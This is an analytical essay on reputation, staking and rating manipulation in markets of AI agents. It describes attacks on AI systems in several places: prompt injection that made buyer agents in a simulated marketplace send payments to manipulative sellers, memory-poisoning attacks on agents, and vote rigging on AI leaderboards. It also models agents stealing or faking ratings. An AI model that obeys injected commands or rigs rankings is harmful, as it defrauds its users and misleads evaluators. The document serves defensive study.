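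A gentler rule would have everyone trust newcomers but stop cooperating altogether as soon as anybody cheats. Nobody would then gain by cheating, but a single mistake or one malicious participant would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no rule does noticeably better than dues, at least when fewer than 30% of participants leave each round. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when new names are free, even if most newcomers are honest.

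Real markets impose milder dues on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention that an eBay seller may wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping, and that people trading cards for the game Magic expected whoever had no reputation to send first. The lower prices that new accounts got in Resnick and colleagues' postcard experiment may be another example.

### What an agent's score describes

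An agent can keep its name and ratings when its model or instructions change. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (*Dissociative Identity*, 2026) point out that its tools, memory and the software that coordinates its parts are just as replaceable. Many changes are innocent. Cloud providers update the models they host, sometimes without notice, and a good operator (whoever runs the agent) fixes faulty instructions.

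Outsiders can change an agent too. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. An agent's rating might then fall because of what an outsider did to it. Someone can also query a trusted agent many times, train a replica on its answers and modify the replica. Buyers may trust the replica because it behaves like the original, although it has no record of its own.

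Buyers therefore need to know whether a score applies to the model, the whole configuration, the operator, or the owner, who profits from the agent and may hire someone else to run it.

| What the score follows | What it can help predict | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistakes common to every agent built on it | Agents share a model but have different instructions or tools |
| Configuration | How the agent behaves as currently set up | The operator changes a part without updating the record |
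| Operator | How carefully someone sets up and supervises agents | One operator runs both good and bad agents |
| Owner | Whether the party that profits tolerates cheating | The owner sells the agent or reopens as a new company |

Buyers would learn little from a score for the model alone, because many agents share the same models. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents relied on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

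Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to AI agents. They argue that it needs someone who persists, remembers and minds being punished, and that a language model does none of these things. They want continuous monitoring and automatic restrictions instead. Their conclusion is too strong. They write that cooperation collapses when pseudonyms are free, but Friedman and Resnick, whom they cite, showed that most of it survives, with newcomers bearing the loss. A penalty can also work without the model minding it, if whoever controls the model loses money and responds.

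Hu and colleagues reply that holding operators responsible works for today's services, which have identifiable operators, but will get harder as agents hire other agents. Their argument is strongest for another case they describe, programs that control their own funds with nobody in charge. They accept that reputation has worked among simulated agents with fixed identities and stable configurations, so the disagreement is largely about whether real markets can maintain those conditions.

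### A better reputation allows a bigger theft

A good record gives an agent more to lose, but customers also trust the agent with more money. Gatta and colleagues model both effects. In their model, an agent's reputation consists of its average rating and the depth of the record behind that rating, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent's volume of business depends on both. In their numerical examples, that volume, as a share of the maximum, is the square root of the product of the two, so an agent with a rating of 0.9 gets 19% of the maximum if its depth is 0.04 and 76% if its depth is 0.64.

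In each period, the agent either works honestly or steals. Honest work earns a fee, minus the cost of doing the work well and of keeping money tied up in a stake. A thief takes part of the value it is currently handling, loses its stake and starts again with a poor reputation. (The "agent" making this choice could be the program or the person controlling it.)

Gatta and colleagues first compare only today's earnings. Stealing can pay more today than honest work if the stake, as a share of the value handled, is below

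(θ − f − k/v) / (1 − a)

where

- θ (theta) is the share of the value handled that a thief can take,
- f is the honest fee, as a share of the same value,
- k is the cost of restarting after a theft,
- v is the largest volume of business the agent can reach, and
- a is what it costs per period to tie up one dollar of stake.

Suppose a thief can take half the value, the fee is 5%, restarting costs 0.1, the maximum volume is 1 and the cost of tying up money is 2%. The threshold is then (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1) / 0.98, or about 36% of the value handled.

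This formula leaves out the cost of good work. If good work costs 0.05 per period, the stake has to reach about 41% before good work earns the agent more today than stealing. With a stake between 36% and 41%, the agent earns the most today by collecting the fee and doing the job badly, so a stake can prevent theft without producing good service.

### When future income is enough

The threshold also leaves out future fees, which may keep an agent honest with a much smaller stake or none. Gatta and colleagues derive exact formulas for the limiting case in which reputations barely change from one period to the next. The table applies these formulas to the same example with no stake, assuming that an agent that steals and restarts gets 1% of the maximum business from then on.

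| Discount factor | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing once and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Theft is profitable only in the first row, where a stake of about 17% would prevent it. Gatta and colleagues note that the discount factor is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, because the next fee comes sooner. So an agent with steady work should need a smaller stake than one hired occasionally for large jobs.

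These figures depend heavily on how slowly the thief rebuilds its business. If it could win back all its customers in fewer than ten periods, stealing would be profitable even with a discount factor of 0.95. A new name may be free to register, but the thief still loses business if customers take a long time to trust it. Dues deter cheating in the same way in Friedman and Resnick's model.

In the slow-moving case, the formulas also show whether a better reputation makes an agent more or less tempted to steal. Without a stake, temptation rises with reputation when

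θ > f / (1 − d)

where d is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of collecting the fee forever on one dollar of business. With a fee of 5% and a discount factor of 0.8, it is 25 cents. A thief can take 50 cents, so each extra dollar of business makes theft more attractive. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth a full dollar and extra business makes the agent more honest. A marketplace that relaxes its checks on highly rated agents could therefore be relaxing them where theft pays best.

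Gatta and colleagues then used a computer to solve the full model, in which reputations rise and fall. They assumed a 6% fee and that a thief could take 70% of the value handled. In an example where reputations changed very slowly, theft without a stake was profitable only for agents with strong reputations. A large enough stake, within the range they tried (up to 30%), made theft unprofitable at every reputation level. Across their examples, larger stakes and higher discount factors generally shrank the range of reputations at which theft was profitable. When reputations changed faster, the temptation to steal no longer consistently rose or fell with reputation, so the simple formulas became less reliable.

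They also compared thieves that had to start under a new name with thieves that kept the old one and took a bad rating. Theft generally attracted more agents when they could keep the old name, because in the model a thief that keeps its name also keeps the depth of its record, and one bad rating lowers the average only a little. A thief that could choose would presumably keep a slightly damaged name and abandon a ruined one. Making new names expensive therefore won't help much unless a serious offence also does lasting damage to the old name.

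### What the stake costs an honest agent

In the theft example, an honest agent loses 0.7% of the value it handles each period by tying up a 36% stake, or about a seventh of its fee. Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that stay honest, a larger stake never increases the effort put into good work and may reduce it. Extra business is worth less to an agent that must tie up more money to handle it, so the agent has less reason to improve its rating. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

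A stake can make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because an honest agent pays to keep the stake tied up in every period, while a thief loses it only once. With a discount factor of 0.95, paying 5 cents per period forever costs as much as losing a dollar today, so if tying up a dollar costs more than 5 cents per period, a larger stake can hurt honest agents more than thieves. In the slow-moving case, Gatta and colleagues prove that this effect never turns an honest agent into a thief, provided the cost of staking stays below the fee. They suggest reducing that cost by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

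The model uses no data from real agents and assumes that every thief loses its whole stake. If a marketplace took the stake from only half of thieves, the 36% threshold would rise to about 73%, more than the thief could steal. It is reasonable to assume that punishment is certain when an agent runs off with a customer's money, but not when an adviser flatters its users.

### What the open standards record

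Developers are already building markets where this kind of theft would be possible. Singh (2026) reports that ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for agent identities and reputations, came from people at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification gives each agent a token in an identity registry, linked to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The token's owner can edit the file, let operators manage it, or transfer the token. Clients post feedback about the agent in a reputation registry. In one version of the specification, scores run from 0 to 100 and the agent is supposed to authorise a client's feedback when it accepts that client's job, so a dishonest agent could refuse to authorise a client it planned to cheat. In the validation registry, an agent's owner or operator can ask an independent checker to examine a piece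 of work and publish the result. The standard leaves it to others to set the checker's incentives.

Two other standards deal with payment. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, as a way to hold a client's money until an evaluator decides whether the job is complete, then pay the agent or refund the client. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets software use digital currency to pay for data, computing or other services over the web.

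| Standard | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Which blockchain address controls an agent's entry, and what clients and checkers reported | Who controls the address, and which model and instructions produced the work |
| ERC-8183 | That a client funded a job and an evaluator accepted or rejected it | Whether the evaluator was competent and independent of the agent |
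| x402 | That one address paid another | Whether the service was any good, and whether one person owns both addresses |

None of these records identifies a person whom a cheated client could sue. Control of an address shows that somebody holds the right cryptographic key, but the holder could be a registered company, an anonymous individual or another program. The ERC-8004 specification acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless, and that false feedback can inflate an agent's reputation. RNWY's *ERC-8004*, a web page from a company that offers identities for agents, claims that more than 24,000 agents registered in the first week on Ethereum's main network. If true, this shows how easy registration is, but not how many people or companies were behind those agents.

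Holding the payment protects clients without identifying anyone, because an agent can't disappear with a fee it hasn't received. But the evaluator has to spot the problem before releasing the money, so ERC-8183 works better for code that can be tested on delivery than for advice that may turn out badly a year later. It also protects only the money it holds, so an agent that manages a client's savings could still steal them.

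### Raising the price of a new name

The most direct remedy is to verify the people behind agents and attach each agent's record to its operator. A banned operator could then not return just by registering another agent, and buyers could see a new agent's connection to earlier ones. But operators lose some privacy, and some honest people will stay away. Friedman and Resnick describe how an impostor deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies. The members agreed to give a coordinator information to check that they were really parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put some newcomers off.

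Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise in which an issuer gives each person only one pseudonym for a particular market. They compare it to putting a new pseudonym in a sealed envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The person signs the outside with her real name. The issuer checks that she has not had a pseudonym before, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the page inside. She can then prove the pseudonym is valid, but even the issuer doesn't know which one is hers. Cryptography can do the same electronically. Ford and Strauss, who also blame disposable identities rather than anonymity, suggest handing out pseudonyms at events that people attend in person.

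One person can run thousands of AI agents, so all of them would have to carry that person's pseudonym. If the pseudonym covers many markets, buyers might work out that the same person runs one agent to discuss an illness and another to look for a job. A pseudonym limited to one market reveals less about them, but someone banned there can start again in another. The person's shared record also hides differences between their agents, so a marketplace might show a separate record for each agent beside it.

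Entry fees make it expensive to register hundreds of names, without requiring identity checks. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a single fee can't suit both rich and poor. Suppose rich participants mind spending a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. In the earlier example, a fee that costs a rich cheat 1 point would then cost a poor participant 100. She would stay out, because she can expect to earn only about 10 points from honest dealing before she leaves. A refundable deposit is easier on honest entrants, but it raises the same problems of capital and judging as a warrant.

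A marketplace can also limit how much business a new agent handles and raise the limit slowly. In the theft example, today's restart cost alone makes stealing unprofitable for an agent that handles less than about 22% of the maximum volume, so small agents would need no stake. The safe limit would be lower if operators could set up replacements more cheaply. Slow starts also prevent some honest sales. In Friedman and Resnick's model, they are less efficient than dues because dues benefit established participants, while nobody gains from a lost sale.

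The limit shouldn't rise just because an agent has completed many jobs. Hu and colleagues warn that agents can complete large numbers of small transactions within hours, then exploit the resulting record in a single valuable one. Requiring a minimum time at each level would slow this down.

None of these measures reveals when an operator changes the model behind a trusted name. Hu and colleagues suggest using cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They acknowledge that the right level of detail is unclear. An agent's memory may change with every conversation, and an operator who would lose years of good ratings by fixing a faulty instruction has a reason not to fix it. A marketplace could instead keep the operator's record through an update and lower the agent's limits until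 the new version passes fresh tests.

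## How ratings are faked, traded and inflated

A seller with bad ratings can try to change them instead of taking a new name. It can pay customers for praise, write its own from other accounts, trade good ratings with other sellers, damage a competitor's score, or frighten customers out of complaining. Ratings can also become useless without fraud if raters grow so generous that nearly every seller has a top score.

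### Paying for praise

In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Sellers typically refunded the purchase price after the reviewer posted a five-star review. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose briefly, and the researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that the manipulation had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for newer products. This suggests that most sellers who bought fake reviews had poor products, rather than good ones that needed a first few reviews.

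The number of fakes a seller needs depends on how many genuine ratings it has. If n ratings average m, and every fake gives five stars, the number of fakes that lifts the average to t is

k = n × (t − m) / (5 − t)

Raising a seller's average from 4.0 to 4.5 takes one fake five-star rating for each genuine rating, since (4.5 − 4.0) / (5 − 4.5) = 1. A seller with 2,000 genuine ratings needs 2,000 fakes, 100 times as many as a seller with 20.

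Platforms can accept ratings only from paying customers. Amazon's paid reviewers could satisfy this rule, because they really bought the product, but the rule makes each fake rating more expensive. Suppose a product sells for $20, costs $8 to make, and the platform keeps $2 of each sale. If the seller refunds the buyer in full, each fake costs the seller $10. The rule gives less protection against AI agents. If an agent's answer costs a few cents to produce and the platform still keeps $2, a fake costs little more than $2. An agent's owner who secretly controls the paying account also doesn't have to find a stranger willing to post the rating.

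### One owner, many raters

Sybil identities are accounts that one party secretly runs. The owner can use them to rate its own agent, paying only for the accounts and any purchases the platform requires. In a rating ring, several real sellers praise each other. This costs them about as little, but if the platform exposes one member, it can trace the others.

One defence is to give more weight to raters whom other trusted participants trust. The best-known method is EigenTrust, which Lei and colleagues mention as a way to contain malicious members of a network. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published it in 2003 for file-sharing networks. It works like this:

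1. Each participant divides one unit of trust among the others, according to how well they have served it.
2. A participant's score is the trust it receives, with each contribution weighted by the giver's own score.
3. Because every score depends on other scores, a computer repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.
4. In each repetition, a fixed share of all trust goes to a few participants that the operator chose in advance as reliable.

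The fourth step limits what a ring can gain. Let a be the fixed share, and let ε be the share of their trust that participants outside the ring give to its members. If the ring's members trust only each other, the ring ends up with a share of all trust equal to

(1 − a) × ε / (a + (1 − a) × ε)

With a at 20% and ε at 1%, the ring gets 3.8% of all trust, whether it has ten accounts or ten thousand. Without the fixed share a, it would eventually get all of it, because trust would flow into the ring and never leave. To gain more, the ring has to persuade outsiders to trust it more. If they give it 5% of their trust instead of 1%, its share rises to 16.7%.

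*AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar principle to payments between AI agents. In its design, a group can't gain more trust from honest agents by adding Sybil accounts.

Somebody still has to choose in advance which participants to trust, and an honest newcomer looks much like a Sybil. A ring can also earn outsiders' trust by doing good work on small jobs. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful reputation formula that treats all accounts alike can resist Sybils. An attacker could build a copy of the whole network out of fake accounts, and a formula that considers only who rated whom would give the copies the same scores as the originals.

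### Attacks on competitors

Lowering a rival's score usually takes fewer fake ratings than raising one's own, because a typical average is further from one star than from five. Lowering a rival from 4.5 to 4.0 takes one fake one-star rating for every six genuine ratings. That is 4 fakes if the rival has 20 ratings and 334 if it has 2,000. Under CARP's complaint penalty, two false complaints could lower a small seller's rating by about half a star.

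The attacker may gain little, because the rival's lost customers can go to any other seller. Accepting ratings only from paying customers also deters this attack better than it deters self-praise, because the attacker pays the rival's full price and gets no refund. For a $20 product, the 4 fakes cost $80 and the 334 cost $6,680, and the rival keeps the profit on those sales. The rule is weakest where a single purchase is cheap and a low score drives away valuable contracts.

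### Fear of retaliation

A seller that can rate its customers can easily discourage complaints. In eBay's original system, each side could see the other's rating immediately, so a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and answer a negative one with a negative one of its own. Buyers who feared this had a reason to leave a positive rating or none at all.

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) examined how buyers and sellers reciprocate each other's ratings in eBay's data and tested remedies in laboratory markets. One remedy hid both ratings until both sides had rated. Another let buyers rate sellers without being rated in return. The changes made ratings more informative and trade more efficient. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

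Delayed disclosure protects a buyer only during the current transaction. A seller that later sees the complaint can refuse the buyer's next order or charge more for it. The two sides can also privately agree to praise each other, which may be easy for AI agents that exchange messages before every deal. Letting only buyers leave ratings prevents retaliatory ratings, but it suits agent markets less well if the same agents both buy and sell, because buyers can behave badly too.

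### When everyone has five stars

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that ratings in online marketplaces rose over time, largely because raters lowered their standards. Raters don't want to harm the person they are rating. As more of them give top marks, a slightly lower mark does more damage, so the next rater feels more pressure to do the same. In one labour market, employers were more critical when they rated workers privately, but those ratings also began to rise once the platform published averages of them.

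Hu and colleagues report that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars. They also note that Uber may remove a driver whose rating falls below its threshold, which gives sympathetic passengers a reason to rate generously. People may feel less sympathy for an AI agent, although a low score still costs its owner money.

Inflation makes ratings less informative even if better sellers still get slightly higher ones. Suppose a good agent earns five stars on 80% of its jobs and a mediocre one on 50%. With about 18 ratings of each, the gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. If raters become more generous and the shares rise to 97% and 92%, reaching that threshold takes about 164 ratings of each. These percentages are invented, but scores that bunch near the top typically lose information in this way.

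A platform can adjust for each rater's habits, so that five stars count for little from somebody who gives everyone five. It can also ask raters which of two agents did better, which prevents this kind of inflation because both can't win. But rankings of AI models show that comparisons can be manipulated in other ways.

### Choosing the luckiest model

On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user sends a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that

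probability that A beats B = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

where A and B stand for the two strengths. The site chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes.

Some companies gained an advantage on this ranking without faking any votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let certain companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers also found no guarantee that the ranked version was the one customers could use.

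Choosing the best score from several versions of a model raises its ranking even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Scores vary more when the versions differ. Two versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

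Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and the Arena has disputed parts of their account. The dispute doesn't affect the experiment with identical copies. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many private versions a company can test. An agent marketplace would need a similar rule. Otherwise, an owner could launch many copies of one agent, advertise the one with the luckiest ratings and retire the rest.

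### Rigging the votes

Researchers have also shown how an attacker could rig the votes, but only in simulations. The attacker first has to work out which models wrote the two anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) identified most models with more than 95% accuracy, using little more than the words in their answers. In its simulation, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 3,100 votes and about 206,000 prompts, because the target model seldom appeared.

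*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient version of the attack, in which the attacker votes on every pair. A vote for a weak model over one of the target's competitors lowers the competitor's rating, which helps the target even when it isn't in the pair. Adding 20,000 votes this way to about 1.7 million genuine ones raised target models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target.

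When the first of these studies appeared, the Arena already limited how often people could vote and looked for malicious users. It was also adding logins and tests to exclude bots, and it said it knew of no real attempts to rig the ranking.

Min and colleagues found that anomaly detection, which looks for unusual voting patterns, gave only partial protection. One detector compared each account's votes with those of ordinary users. When the attacker cast about a fifth of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of its gain. A filter that discarded votes contradicting the existing ranking still let the best attacks gain six places or more. Such a filter could also discard honest votes for an underrated model.

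Programs that detect fake reviews also flag genuine ones. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) describes a program that identified fake book reviews with just over 75% accuracy. If a program classifies both fake and genuine reviews correctly 75% of the time, and 5% of reviews are fake, 86% of the reviews it flags are genuine.

A newer study suggests that the weakness remains if fake votes get through. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. They tried three kinds of attack:

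- Voting for the target whenever it appeared, and otherwise for the weaker model, raised models by up to 15 places. A slower method that calculated the best vote each time managed 20. Both could add up to 10,000 votes, but small gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000.
- Adding up to ten copies of another model raised a target by up to 15 places, though usually by one to seven. The copies helped when the target beat that model more reliably than its competitors did.
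- Asking questions in a language that the target handled unusually well let the attacker favour it without first identifying the anonymous models.

Together, the attacks raised a model by up to 45 places. The tests used stored votes, so they don't show how many fake votes would get past the Arena's current checks. Changing a larger ranking also takes more votes. The second attack is especially relevant to agent marketplaces, because anyone who can list extra agents cheaply could change a comparative ranking without casting any dishonest votes.

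### AI buyers and false credentials

A false reputation helps a business only if buyers believe it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market from Microsoft, where AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. Some businesses put false material in their descriptions, such as a Michelin Guide listing, invented customer reviews, or a warning that rivals might cause food poisoning. Others included hidden commands telling the buying agent to choose them, an attack known as prompt injection.

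Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt at manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the false claims, though Gemini was vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. OpenAI's older GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business, and false credentials and reviews also drew extra payments from the two small models. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

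The fake reviews were only text written by the seller, and the market had no rating system, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would notice fake ratings on a platform they had reason to trust. It also doesn't show that an agent that resists false reviews can recognise true ones, because an agent that ignored all reviews, and so learned nothing from honest customers, would pass the same test.

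Buyers may also ignore good information. In Magentic Marketplace, every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. In such a market, a seller might gain more from answering quickly than from improving its reputation, honestly or otherwise.

*Agent Bazaar* (2026) tested buyers in a simulated used-car market where one dishonest party secretly ran several of the 12 sellers. The ratings distinguished honest sellers, who kept almost perfect reputations, from dishonest ones, whose reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 out of 1. When nine sellers were dishonest, those nine earned only 10% to 17% of revenue, so buyers avoided many bad offers, but they didn't use the difference in reputation consistently. When six sellers were dishonest, extra software that made Gemini buyers more sceptical cut the dishonest sellers' share by about 30%, with little effect on trade. Each condition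 had only three runs.

### What the agent registries contain

Ratings in real agent registries appear to be much less reliable than those in Agent Bazaar. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all feedback in ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They flagged reviewers as likely Sybils if their accounts could be traced to the same original source of funds.

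| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 122,798 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

The flags are evidence of coordination, but they don't prove fraud. Unrelated people may have funded their accounts from the same exchange, and one company might use several accounts to run honest automated checks. But some groups moved through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated rating than the opinions of separate customers. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

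On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the type that x402 normally uses. The registries stop an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but either can rate it from a new account.

Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. It isn't clear what the people behind the flagged ratings hoped to gain. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received just $0.70. The study didn't measure whether the ratings misled any customers.

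The typical fee for posting a fake rating was about 0.27 cents on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum, so the 2,000 fakes in the earlier example would cost $5.40 or $110. An attacker may need only one, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 existing ratings. The ERC-8004 specification warns against using unfiltered averages and leaves it to other services to select trustworthy reviewers. But Xiong and colleagues say the reviewer-reputation systems it relies on don't exist yet.

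Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting ratings to a fixed scale, asking for proof of payment, capping the influence of each source of funds, and replacing the average with the median. They haven't tested these changes. An attacker needs about half the ratings to control a median, but if most customers give five stars, nearly every agent will have a median of five. Proof of payment can't show that the payer was independent, and a cap on each source of funds could also limit the influence of honest reviewers who use the same exchange.

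### Whether incentives reduce manipulation

No study appears to show that an incentive scheme made AI agents manipulate ratings less. The vote-rigging studies tested whether defences could withstand attacks the researchers had programmed. Yang and colleagues measured how their penalty and written notes affected false product claims, and in their gaming test they asked sellers to keep complaints low rather than to forge ratings. Agent Bazaar's sceptical buyers reduced what dishonest sellers earned, which could eventually discourage them, but the published results don't show the sellers becoming more honest.

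In a direct test, researchers would give AI sellers a budget to spend on better work, fake praise or false complaints against rivals. They could vary the price of a fake, the chance of detection and the penalty, and count how many fakes the sellers bought. They would also need to watch for sellers that switched to a cheaper form of manipulation. If a rule made fake praise expensive, for example, sellers might file false complaints against rivals instead.

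## Putting reviewers' money at risk

Fake ratings are cheap in the agent registries partly because a dishonest rater has nothing to lose. A staked review gives raters something to lose:

1. A reviewer deposits money.
2. The system assigns her a piece of work, such as an agent's answer or one step of its reasoning.
3. She gives a verdict, for example "good" or "bad".
4. The system compares her verdict with a reference.
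5. If the two match, she earns a reward. If they don't, the system may slash her deposit.

A reviewer's stake backs their judgment of another party's work, unlike a seller's warrant, which backs the seller's own claim. What the reviewer gets paid for depends on the reference.

| Reference | What earns the reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Being right | The outcome may take years or never become known |
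| Random audit | Being right, as far as the auditor can tell | Somebody has to pay a competent auditor |
| Other reviewers' verdicts | Agreeing with them | A mistake that most reviewers make counts as correct |

Other reviewers' verdicts are the tempting choice, because they are quick to collect and exist even for work that nobody can check.

The deposit can be reputation instead of money. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a publishing system where AI agents review one another's papers and lose reputation if they vouch for a paper whose reasoning turns out to be padding. Dogah has designed the staking mechanism but not built it.

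### Counting agreement as correctness

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of staked reviews for checking the reasoning of AI models. A longer paper with the same title (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) expands the system. It splits a model's written reasoning into segments and sends each one to computer programs, language models or human experts, depending on its difficulty. Reviewers submit their verdicts in coded form and reveal them only after voting closes, so they can't copy each other. A segment passes if reviewers holding at least 66% of the panel's stake approve it.

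Each human reviewer has a reputation r between 0 and 1. After every vote, it becomes

new r = (1 − γ) × r + γ × (1 if the vote was correct, 0 if not)

The default value of γ (gamma) is 0.1, so one incorrect vote lowers a reputation of 0.90 to 0.81. An incorrect vote also leads to a slash with probability

p = pmin + (pmax − pmin) × (1 − r)

In the 2026 paper's example, a correct vote earns 6 and a slash costs 8. With pmin at 0.35 and pmax at 0.5, an incorrect vote carries a 35% risk of a slash for a reviewer with a perfect reputation and a 50% risk for one with a reputation of zero. (The 2025 paper set pmin at 0.2, which fails one of the conditions in its own proof.)

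Huang and colleagues define an incorrect vote as "one that disagrees with consensus". A reviewer who spots an error that most of the panel misses therefore loses reputation and may lose money.

They prove that honest reviewers almost certainly make a profit and that reviewers who always vote wrongly almost certainly lose. But the proof uses an honest reviewer's error rate, 30%, as her chance of disagreeing with the consensus, which makes sense only if the consensus is always right. Their own formula suggests that the consensus often won't be right. They consider panels of five human experts, in which each seat has a 10% chance of going to a malicious voter and at least four votes must be correct. They put the chance of success at 84.7%, but the formula gives about 39%.

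Reviewers can also do well without reading anything. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of reasoning segments are correct, so someone who approves everything will usually match the consensus. If the consensus approves 80% of segments, this reviewer would average about 4.2 per segment in the long run with the payments above. An honest reviewer who matches the consensus 70% of the time would average about 3.3 and have a lower reputation.

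Huang and colleagues suggest catching such reviewers by hiding segments with known errors among the real ones. In this example, approving everything pays less than honest reviewing only if more than one segment in eight is a planted error. A planted error is in effect an audit whose answer the system already knows, so this remedy reintroduces a check against the truth.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers also tested the system on 200 samples of reasoning with known errors. It judged 72.4% correctly, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes, the system's score fell to 63.4% and the majority vote's to 61.4%. The system's lead therefore shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0, although the researchers write that it grows as more votes are corrupted. In a small test with 15 doctoral students and ten maths problems, the full system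 scored 0.89 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.77 for the students alone. These tests concern how best to combine verdicts, and none compared reviewers who had money at stake with reviewers who didn't, so they don't show whether stakes make anyone more honest.

### The reviewer who expects to be outvoted

Suppose a reviewer notices a subtle flaw and is 70% sure that the work is bad. She thinks most of her colleagues will miss it, and expects the majority to say "good" with a probability of 80%. She gains 1 if she matches the majority and loses 1 if she doesn't. Her expected earnings are

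from saying "bad": 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6

from saying "good": 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6

The system pays reviewers to agree with one another, and she can agree with the others only by hiding what she found. She has this incentive even though nobody has bribed or threatened her. Secret voting doesn't remove it, because she only needs to guess what the others will say.

Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper competition that readers won by choosing the faces most other readers would choose. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets that run on blockchains, notes that voting systems with this incentive often work anyway, because voters settle on the truth as the obvious answer. The truth is not obvious when a flaw is subtle or when most reviewers already believe the mistake.

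Now suppose the truth settles a share s of cases, and the majority settles the rest. The reviewer can then expect

from saying "bad": 0.4 × s − 0.6 × (1 − s) = s − 0.6

from saying "good": −0.4 × s + 0.6 × (1 − s) = 0.6 − s

Honesty pays only once s reaches 60%, which is a lot of checking for a system meant to make checking unnecessary.

The system could check less often if it raised the rewards and penalties in the cases it did check. If it checked 10% of cases, the rewards and penalties in those cases would have to be at least 13.5 times as large as in the others. An honest reviewer would then risk a heavy loss if her 70% judgment turned out to be wrong.

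A simpler scheme would pay the reviewer a flat fee for every unchecked case instead of paying her for agreement. Honesty would then be her best choice however often cases were checked, as with the Brier score. But the flat fee gives her no reason to read the work carefully, so the checks would still have to be frequent enough, or the penalties large enough, to make careful reading worth the effort.

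### Rewarding honest verdicts without the truth

Where nobody can check the work at all, the system can still avoid paying for simple agreement. In 2005, Nolan Miller and two of the eBay researchers, Resnick and Zeckhauser, proposed peer prediction, which rewards a verdict for helping to predict what another reviewer says. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted for language models, a verdict earns

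score = log(chance of the other verdict, given this one / chance of the other verdict overall)

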